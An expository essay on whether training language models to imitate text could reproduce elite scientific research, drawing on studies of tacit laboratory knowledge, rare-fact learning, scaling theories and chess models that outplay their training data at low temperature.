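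### Lasers, sapphire and pork fat

The best-known evidence that scientific papers omit essential skills comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, whose paper *The TEA Set* (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

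Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. *Collins*, a course page on his work, quotes his 1985 book *Changing Order*, which reports that nobody succeeded with help from a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself.

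One of the missing details was the length of a wire in the laser. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long and had too much inductance (opposition to changes in current) for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

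Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One British laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to be very precise, and couldn't make the electrodes. Another British laboratory made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which also worked.

Some of this knowledge could have been written down, so it was not tacit in Polanyi's sense. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, but "not the whole truth". Laboratories published the early articles mainly to claim priority. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, though the laboratory had first phoned the scientists who wrote it. More complete papers might have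 made some of the visits unnecessary.

In a later case, several of the crucial details were already in print. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) studies measurements of the quality factor of sapphire crystals. This quality factor, which is unrelated to the $Q$ of a scientist, describes how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Physicists in other countries wanted to use sapphire for mirrors in gravitational wave detectors, but until 1999 none of them had measured more than about 50 million.

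To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay. Friction at the thread or the clamp drains energy and makes the result too low. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group still got no higher than about 20 million when it tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks. It passed 100 million in June 1999, after another week with Checkhov. By September, a member of the group had repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

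The Russians had already written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. But exactly how much fat to use can't be put into words. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found that this worked with some people's skin and not with others'. The same book showed a crystal on a very short thread, but readers could easily assume that the diagram wasn't to scale.

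Collins sorts what passes between scientists on such visits into five kinds:

| Kind of knowledge | Why it isn't in the paper | How someone else can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal lacks space | Visiting the laboratory |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that others need to be told | Watching each other work |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures can't convey it | Having someone point to it |
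| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | Picking up the habit without noticing, or waiting for the science to explain it |
| Uncognizable | People don't know how they do it, as with speaking grammatically | Apprenticeship and unconscious copying |

The last two kinds spread when one person copies another, and neither needs to understand what is being passed on. Imitation learning works the same way, so an imitator might pick them up from a detailed enough recording of the work, even though it couldn't get them from papers. Notebooks also help. For example, the ones in Glasgow recorded whose skin had greased each thread.

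Researchers can also rediscover a missing skill. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian results, using tungsten wire. But rediscovery takes trial and error on a real crystal, with each measurement showing how well an attempt worked. An imitator could do the same if it had learned how people experiment and had access to a laboratory, though it would then be learning the skill from its experiments on the crystal rather than from the written record.

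### What a scientific paper leaves out

Papers leave out more than laboratory technique. In the radio talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Medawar (1964) argued that their usual format also misrepresents how scientists think. He objected that authors write as if they had gathered facts with an empty mind and asked what the facts meant only in the discussion section, though he didn't claim the facts themselves were false. In reality, scientists start with a hypothesis, which they use to choose experiments and judge which observations are relevant.

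Medawar admitted he was exaggerating, and he was describing biology papers. But if he was even partly right, a model that imitates papers would learn little about at least four parts of research.

The most obvious gap is abandoned attempts, such as the suspensions that failed in Glasgow. A list of publications shows which problems someone worked on, but not which ones they considered and turned down. The Glasgow group kept going through months of failure largely because it had worked beside Checkhov and trusted him, a reason that would be out of place in a paper.

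Papers also rarely explain how researchers knew when to stop measuring. Before Checkhov's visits, the Glasgow physicists might run the experiment several times in a morning, get the same value each time and accept it. Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result. He also showed them how to check a surprising result. When the group couldn't get a high value from a crystal he had left them, he went back to the Moscow notebooks and found the crystal was not as good as he had said.

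Collins suggests a small remedy in which experimenters report how hard their result was to get. They might write that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. A reader, or an imitator, would then know how long to persevere. But this would help only with future papers, and it would give the number of failures without describing them.

### Two arguments about what text can teach

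Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely by having it imitate human words. He made this argument in 2022 in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic. Point 32 of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's edited version of the list, is that "Words only trace our real thoughts." He argues that most human thinking happens below the surface, so no dataset can contain it.

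He allows, as an exception, that a system might be powerful enough to reconstruct the people who wrote the words, but he would no longer call that imitating human thought. This is a problem for anyone who wants copies of researchers because they expect the copies to be safe. That safety argument relies on the copy being like the person, and a system that reconstructs people from their words might produce their research without thinking as they do.

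A year later, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did, which seems to support the opposite view. For example, a web page might list numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97", but a reader going from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict what comes next. With much larger primes, multiplying would still be easy, but factorising could be practically impossible.

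Researchers write the results section of a paper by running the experiment and recording what happened, whereas a model has to predict the results from the text before them. Next-token prediction is therefore not limited to the ability of the people who wrote the text. Training may still not produce a model that exceeds them, because most of any text is much easier to predict than experimental results.

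The two arguments are compatible, because a model can learn about hidden thinking only when the thinking affects the text. Let $X$ be a text and $Z$ the unwritten work behind it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular history, given the text, is

$$P(Z \mid X) \propto P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)$$

If a physicist would write exactly the same paper after three attempts as after 165, then $P(X \mid Z)$ is the same for both histories, and reading the paper doesn't change the model's prior guess, $P(Z)$. No model, however clever, can do better from that paper alone. It could improve the guess by reading other physicists' accounts of how long such work takes, if anyone has written them.

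### Inferring the missing thoughts

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to fill in this kind of gap. They treated web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process, had a language model write out the missing part and trained another model on both. The method has four steps:

1. A program splits each document into passages of about eight sentences.
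2. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, reads the passage and the three before it. It then writes the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to the passage.
3. The new model trains on the original text and these inferred thoughts by ordinary next-token prediction. Half the time, at random, the thought comes before its passage, so the model learns to think and then write. Otherwise it comes afterwards, so the model learns to infer thoughts from text.
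4. When the trained model gets a new problem, it writes out a thought before it answers.

The team applied this to a small model with 1.1 billion parameters and 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. The resulting model scored 25.4% on MATH, a test of competition problems. A model trained repeatedly on the same text scored 5.7%, and one trained on nearly 17 times as much fresh text scored 11.2%. If something similar worked for research papers, the scarcity of text by elite researchers would matter less.

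However, much of the gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of mathematics. The team also had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the documents with detailed reasoning included. A model trained on these paraphrases scored 19.4%, achieving about 70% of the improvement over repeating the original text. Most of the rest seems to come from keeping the thoughts separate from the text and paired with the right passage.

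A second experiment relied less on GPT-4o-mini, which supplied thoughts for only the first 240 million tokens. After that, the small model wrote its own. For each passage it produced four candidate thoughts and gave each a weight,

$$w = \frac{P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

where $q(Z \mid X)$ is the probability that the model would propose thought $Z$ after reading passage $X$. It then picked one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights. If two thoughts are equally plausible and the model proposes them equally often, but one makes the passage four times as probable, the model picks that one four times as often.

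A new model then trained on the chosen thoughts and wrote better ones for the next round. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and the models beat others given the same amount of training on the original text alone. This is still close to pure imitation, because the weights are higher for thoughts that fit what a human wrote, and the model was not scored on solving problems correctly during this training.

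Ruan and colleagues point out that they tested only a small model on mostly mathematical text. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell over successive rounds, although it recovered when they trained the model on similar problems. More importantly for research, each thought covers only one short passage, and the researchers doubt that such thoughts can capture the planning behind something as long as a research paper.

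The inferred thoughts may also not resemble what the authors really thought. The team judged them by how much they helped the next model, and an explanation can help without describing how the authors reasoned. In one example, a web page on a statistical method has instructions to centre the data first, and GPT-4o-mini adds that uncentred data would give misleading results. A good teacher might add the same explanation, but it doesn't show how anyone discovered the method or what they tried before it. Records of work in progress, such as the Polymath discussions, would allow a direct comparison between inferred thoughts and real ones.

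### Can a model learn research taste?

Research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems and approaches will prove fruitful, may be easier to recover than laboratory skill. Papers rarely explain the judgement, but they do report how the chosen approach turned out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tests whether a model can predict such results. The model gets a research goal and two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicts which did better on a set of benchmarks.

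A comparison between an AI system and 25 experts used 45 difficult pairs of ideas about language processing. The experts made each prediction in a group of five, spending more than 45 minutes on it in total. The experts were right 48.9% of the time and the AI system 64.4%.

That means the experts got 22 pairs right and the system got 29. If the experts and the system were equally good and their errors were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by luck about one time in seven. The experts also did no better than chance, so beating them on these pairs is a modest achievement. They may well do better on ordinary pairs, since these were chosen to be difficult. There is no evidence that these experts had exceptional taste.

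*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) follows Wen and colleagues in training models to pick which of two research ideas scored higher on a benchmark, using 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards. Models trained this way learn from outcomes rather than by imitating researchers' judgements, and the training doesn't require reinforcement learning.

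But these outcomes come from published results, which base models also see during training. By Yudkowsky's second argument, a model that gets better at predicting results sections has to get better at judging which ideas work. Imitation could therefore teach some of the same judgement, although far less directly, because results are a tiny part of the training text. A model trained by either method would learn little from ideas that researchers tried and never published. Both studies also start from a goal that someone has already chosen, so they don't test whether a model can find a problem worth working on.

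A broader test gave much worse results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas from AI agents based on six current language models, and compared them with what human researchers in those areas went on to do. The agents reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cited, and only 18% at matching their ideas. They often chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers, but seldom the same concrete approaches.

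This can't be blamed on imitation, since today's leading models have also had reward optimisation. A low match isn't necessarily a sign of bad taste either, because someone with exceptional taste might score badly by proposing things the rest of the field hasn't thought of. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

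The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because an idea in a published paper has usually survived its author's own experiments. The reviewers also work in the fields they are judging, and may undervalue an idea for the same reasons that nobody else has pursued it. The inventors of the TEA laser went ahead despite being told, in writing and in conversation, that it couldn't possibly work. When they submitted the first article about it, a referee found it not particularly interesting and the journal rejected it. A model that had learned to judge research from the literature of the time might well have rated the article just as low.

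## Do language models learn what is rare in their training data?

Papers by elite researchers would make up less than a thousandth of a large training corpus, and any one researcher's papers far less. A model that learned only what is common in its data would miss most of what distinguishes those papers. Most of the evidence on whether models learn rare material concerns facts, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in the training text and then ask a model about it.

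### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in two sets of general-knowledge questions (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

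People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. For stronger evidence, the team trained a smaller model, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on the rarest ones, most of which the original model had already got wrong. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the team estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare questions.

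No existing model is close to that size, yet the best ones now store most of the rare facts in at least one test. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and had it supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact in several ways without the passage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% from the most visited fifth. When it had to answer immediately, however, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

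Letting the model reason before answering raised these figures to about 83% and 96%. Such models learn to reason at length partly through reward optimisation, so this gain is weak evidence about imitation. The storage figures are more relevant, but even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a remark in a single paper.

The scientific literature is a harder test. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics, and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. The second topic is a severe test because a perfect answer would have to list nearly a third of those works.

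Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. In the curve that Smith and colleagues fitted, accuracy falls about as much when a topic has a tenth as much literature as when the model is half the size. This is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways, and one author co-founded the service that checked the references.

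*NanoKnow* (2026) found the same dependence on frequency in a small model whose training data are public. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five. The best models now agree so often on common facts that *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) looks for test questions in text that developers' filters normally discard.

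### Why rare cases need memorising

A pattern that appears once gives a learner nothing to generalise from. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a good learner should memorise such cases anyway if the data has a long tail, meaning that many kinds of example are each rare but together common. In photographs of birds, the tail includes unusual species, odd angles and poor light.

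Suppose a training set of $n$ examples contains only one of a certain kind. Memorising it will help if about one in $n$ examples in the world is of that kind, because another will probably turn up, but it is almost useless if the kind is far rarer. The learner can't tell from one example which is the case, so it does best by memorising all such examples, including those that will probably never be useful.

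Feldman considered a training set of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the training examples would be the only one of their kind. A learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which would err about 15% of the time if there were ten possible labels.

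A strange step that appears in only one research paper might be a great scientist's trick or a mistake. A model with no other information to tell them apart would have to memorise both, and would still not know which to use. Feldman's proofs are also about programs that sort examples into categories, not programs that write text. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets, and warns that memorising can do harm when many of the examples are wrong.

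### How many exposures a fact needs

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. A program wrote the biographies, with varied wording, from each person's birth date, university, employer and a few other attributes. Each appearance of a fact counted as one exposure, whatever the wording. Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100.

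They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for a model to learn anything about them. At 100 exposures, this cut knowledge of the useful biographies by a factor of 20. The table gives the approximate number of useful bits per parameter, calculated from their published ratios. A dash means they give no figure.

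| Exposures per fact | Useful text only | Seven-eighths junk | Seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | – | 0.67 | – |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | – |

The label in the last column was a special token at the start of every useful biography. The model learned from the data alone that text after this token was worth storing, and the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's domain name could serve the same purpose. They also found that junk does no harm if it is repetitive enough, as when the filler repeatedly described the same 1,000 people.

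Repeating a fact more often in the training data doesn't always make a model learn it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies until they made up about 30% of the training text. At 20%, it had still learned almost none after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

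The difference probably comes from the other text in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk was nearly impossible to learn, so it slowed learning without using up the model's capacity, whereas web text is full of patterns worth learning. Gu and colleagues compare a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack with the items that have the most value for their size. Common patterns in web text lower the loss more per unit of capacity than rare biographies do, so a small model uses its capacity on those patterns first.

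In a larger model, there is room left for rarer things. Gu and colleagues derive a threshold frequency that a fact must exceed for a model of size $M$ to learn it:

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In the experiments, the exponent $\alpha+1$ was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Three families of open models showed a similar trend on questions about real facts, although the slope varied between families.

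### A source that makes up one part in a million

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn from a source that makes up one millionth of a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The source would have 22 million tokens, or about 3,700 papers. Under the earlier assumptions, that is roughly what 18 elite researchers would write in their careers.

If the developer trains on the corpus once, a method that the researchers use in every paper gets about 3,700 exposures. A method they use in one paper out of 37 gets 100, and an idea they mention once gets one. Going by Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the model would probably learn the common method, but without a label it might lose most of the rarer one. The idea mentioned once gets far fewer exposures than any fact that Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned. So the model would learn the researchers' habits more easily than their best single ideas, unless other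 people took up those ideas and wrote about them.

The developer could also repeat the source. Training on it 100 times would take 2.2 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the corpus, which would add very little computation. But repetition would work only if the model had enough capacity. At the threshold that Gu and colleagues found for their 70-million-parameter model, each of the 320,000 biographies took up about one millionth of the training text. The developer's entire source, without repetition, takes up about the same share of its corpus, so it would be enough to teach that model roughly one biography.

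By the same trend, the threshold for a model with a trillion parameters would be about 60,000 times lower, leaving capacity for tens of thousands of short biographies. This extrapolates far beyond the largest models in the experiments, and a scientific idea takes more capacity than a birth date. But the trend suggests that a very large model is more likely to be limited by too few exposures than by too little capacity, and a developer can add exposures.

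### From rare facts to rare skills

Rare facts may not matter much for research, since a model can look them up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the relevant paragraph from Wikipedia, the models no longer had trouble with questions about rare facts. Looking things up helps much less with a skill, meaning a procedure that works on new cases, as addition works on sums a person has never seen.

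Skills can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues took a corpus of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the result with web text. There were nearly 100 million possible questions, so a model could hardly pass by memorising the answers. Models failed until the examples were common enough or the models were large enough, and then improved quickly. Finding a slope is a very simple skill, and the team left more complex reasoning for later work.

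Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a general theory of the order in which models learn skills. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a piece or hasn't. The pieces differ in how often they help to predict the next token. If $k$ is a piece's rank, with the most frequently useful piece first, then the share of tokens it helps with is

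$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A model learns a piece once it has trained on at least $\tau$ examples of it, so with $D$ tokens of training data it learns every piece for which $D\,p_k \ge \tau$. As a hypothetical example, a skill that helps with one token in a billion and needs 1,000 examples would require a trillion tokens of training text. Rarer skills would require more data or, if capacity is the limit, a larger model.

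They tested this on 500 small puzzles, some of which appeared much more often than others. Each puzzle asked whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Networks tended to learn the more common puzzles first, and they learned each one fairly suddenly. The average loss still fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these small drops.

For language models, $\alpha$ is about 0.083. If the theory is right, doubling the number of pieces a model has learned lowers the loss that further learning could remove by only about 6%. Next-token prediction therefore puts very little pressure on a model to learn rare skills, and a developer watching the average loss could easily fail to notice whether the model has learned them.

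Evidence that real language models work this way is tentative. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 predictions by a very small model into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The group sizes fell off at roughly the predicted rate, with a wide margin of error. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn comes in separate pieces, and they concede that some skills may depend on others. If so, models might learn a research skill late because it builds on many others, even if examples of it are common. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast models improve with further training, which suggests that they may learn rare skills sooner than it predicts.

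### Is elite ability one rare skill or many common ones?

If great researchers have a skill that almost nobody else has, the thresholds for rare skills apply to it. If they are instead good at many ordinary things at once, as Shockley's hurdles suggest, a model could learn each of those things from thousands of competent people.

Some research ability plausibly depends on rare skills, and some on rare combinations of common ones. The Glasgow physicists who couldn't match the Moscow measurements on sapphire lacked a few specific skills, whereas most of Shockley's hurdles call for individually common abilities. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes the distinction even less clear by arguing that memorising rare examples can help a network handle new combinations.

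A model that learns several skills separately won't necessarily combine them. Suppose that one paper in ten shows great skill at any given one of Shockley's eight hurdles, and that the skills are independent. A model could then learn each skill from 10% of the literature, but only one paper in 100 million would show all eight. A model that imitates those papers accurately also learns how rarely the eight skills occur together, so it might almost never use them all at once, even if it is able to.

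Michaud and colleagues' theory suggests a test of which account is right. As models grow, performance should improve gradually on a task that depends on many skills with very different frequencies, but stay poor and then jump on one that depends on a single rare skill. They found that predictions of most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, so ordinary text seems to draw on many skills at once. The decisive steps in elite research could well be different, since they are unusual almost by definition. Testing this would require base models of several sizes, because reward optimisation could itself cause a jump.

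### Making a small source count

Gu and colleagues found that removing part of a source can help a model learn more from it. Their model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when these made up 30% of the training text. When they kept only 56% of the people, so that each one appeared more often, accuracy across the original set rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. With real biographies from Wikipedia, dropping half the people quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. A developer with a small model might therefore do better by training it on a few elite researchers than by including all of them.

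Their other remedy is to restate the facts in short entries, each giving only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and add these to the Wikipedia biographies. When the entries contained 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many. Birth dates are easy to compress like this, but it is much harder to see how to compress a way of reasoning.

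Paraphrasing exposes a model to the same information repeatedly in different words, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that each further round of rewording a small corpus helped less. A method called EntiGraph does better by having a language model write more varied texts about what the corpus contains.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) started with a corpus of 1.3 million tokens, close to the estimate for one elite researcher's career, and used GPT-4 to expand it to 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many. Llama 3 8B was trained on the new text by ordinary next-token prediction, then answered questions about the original texts without access to them. Its accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of accuracy. Training on all 455 million tokens improved accuracy by 80% as much as giving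 the model the original texts during the test would have.

One person's published work is therefore large enough for a model to learn its contents. But the questions tested whether the model had learned what was in the texts, not whether it could produce new work of the same quality. GPT-4 also wrote the extra text, so a model trained on an expanded version of a physicist's papers would mostly imitate GPT-4's account of the physicist. It might learn every result in the papers without getting better at choosing the next problem.

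## Does imitating a crowd produce its average member or something better?

A faithful imitator that had learned every research skill in its training data would still use the rare skills as rarely as people do. The quality of its work would then depend on how it combines the people it learned from. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), describes a common confusion about how an agent that only mimics an expert could outperform that expert. Part of the answer is that a language model mimics a crowd, and a crowd can do better than any of its members.

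### Why a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start by proving a limit. Take $k$ experts, and let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ in situation $x$. For each situation in the training data, chance decides which expert answers. A model reaches the lowest cross-entropy by learning the average of their probabilities, which is the mixture:

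$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Now score every answer by how good it is, and let $R(f)$ be the average score of someone who answers according to $f$. The model gives each answer with the experts' average probability, so it also earns their average score:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model can't beat the best expert. More data or computing power wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes unlimited amounts of both.

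Suppose 999 ordinary researchers each solve a certain kind of problem in 1% of attempts, and one exceptional researcher solves it in 50%. A perfect imitator of all 1,000 would solve it in about 1.05% of attempts, because it has learned the exceptional researcher's methods but uses them in only about one attempt in 1,000.

### Lower temperatures turn the model into a vote

Developers can change how a model chooses among its answers without retraining it. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one:

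$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the earlier example, where 70% of researchers ran a control experiment, a temperature of 0.2 raises the model's probability of running it from 70% to nearly 99%. Unlike reward optimisation, a low temperature favours the control only because most researchers ran it. If only 30% had, the same temperature would have cut the probability from 30% to about 1%.

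As the temperature approaches zero, the model increasingly gives the answer to which the experts together assign the most probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing this answer scores higher than the best expert, so does a model at any low enough temperature. For example, two chess players might each find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise make a mistake, one always A and the other always B. A model that imitates both equally gives the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%, so at a very low temperature it plays the right move almost every time.

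A majority vote helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, that rises to more than 99.9%. But if they all know the same 55% of the answers and get the rest wrong, the majority is right only 55% of the time, however many people vote.

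When there are more options, a correct answer can win with very few votes. If 3% of players know the best move in some position and the other 97% split evenly among 40 wrong moves, each wrong move gets about 2.4%, so the best move wins narrowly. But if 10% of players make the same mistake, the best move loses. The table gives the probability that the model plays the best move in each case.

| Temperature | Mistakes spread evenly over 40 moves | 10% share one mistake, the rest spread over 39 moves |
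|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 17% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 64% | practically zero |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | practically zero |

In the last column, lowering the temperature makes the model worse. At a temperature of 1, it would find the best move three times in 100, and a verifier could pick out that move.

An insight that only elite researchers have would get about 0.1% of the vote. It would win only if the rest of the field split roughly evenly among about a thousand alternatives. Researchers seldom disagree that widely, because they learn from the same textbooks and papers. For instance, people building a TEA laser from its circuit diagram would have voted to put the capacitor in the wrong place.

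### Weak chess players and their imitators

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from the chess website Lichess. They made three training sets from a database of about a billion games, limiting players' ratings to 1000 in the first set, 1300 in the second and 1500 in the third. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the written record of each game, character by character. The networks never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The team rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

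At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though the team elsewhere reports about 1450 for the first. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. As the theory predicts, these two networks surpassed the best players in their data only at low temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass the best players in its data.

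The idea for *Transcendence* came from Maia 1, an earlier chess program that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500. A blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024) about the work gives the average player's rating as about 1500, so imitating weak players had produced an average player.

The gains came mainly from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the first network, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and blunder at different moments. Even at the lower temperature, the network played Stockfish's top-ranked move only about 30% of the time, up from 23%.

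To explain why the third network didn't improve on its players, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players in each group disagreed about what to do in the same position. If $f(y \mid x)$ is the share of players who choose move $y$ in position $x$, and $n$ is the number of legal moves, the measure is

$$H = \frac{-\sum_y f(y \mid x)\log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 n}$$

Disagreement is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. It is 0.4 if there are 32 legal moves and players choose only four of them, equally often. Average disagreement over roughly 3,000 common positions per group fell as the rating limit rose.

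The team suggests that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. If that is right, 2000-rated players know something that 1500-rated players don't, and voting among 1500-rated players can't supply it.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The measure leaves out most middle-game positions, because they are unique in the data. It also counts all disagreement, whether or not the most popular move is a good one. And all three networks ended up near 1500, so networks of this size may have trouble playing much better without seeing the board. Training larger networks on the same games would help tell these explanations apart.

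Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. They present no evidence that low temperatures lead to novel abstract reasoning.

### Is a great researcher an ordinary one without the mistakes?

Removing mistakes could still matter a great deal in research. If researchers make the right choice at each of Shockley's eight hurdles 70% of the time, they clear all eight in only about 6% of projects. A model that always made the most common choice would clear all eight every time, and so succeed about 17 times as often as the people it learned from. It could do this even if few papers in its data showed skill at every hurdle, because it would pick the most common choice at each hurdle separately.

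Low-temperature sampling helps only where the right choice is also the most common one. If a researcher must first think of a problem that nobody else is working on, the most common choice is wrong by definition. Low-temperature sampling could therefore produce an unusually reliable researcher who rarely has an original idea.

Voting is also harder in ordinary text than in chess. Everyone who favours a chess move writes it in nearly the same way, but researchers can express one idea in many ways. If 30% of them favour a good idea and divide evenly among ten wordings, each wording gets 3%. A bad idea that 10% of them favour, always in the same words, could then win. Running many copies of the model and counting their conclusions would avoid this problem.

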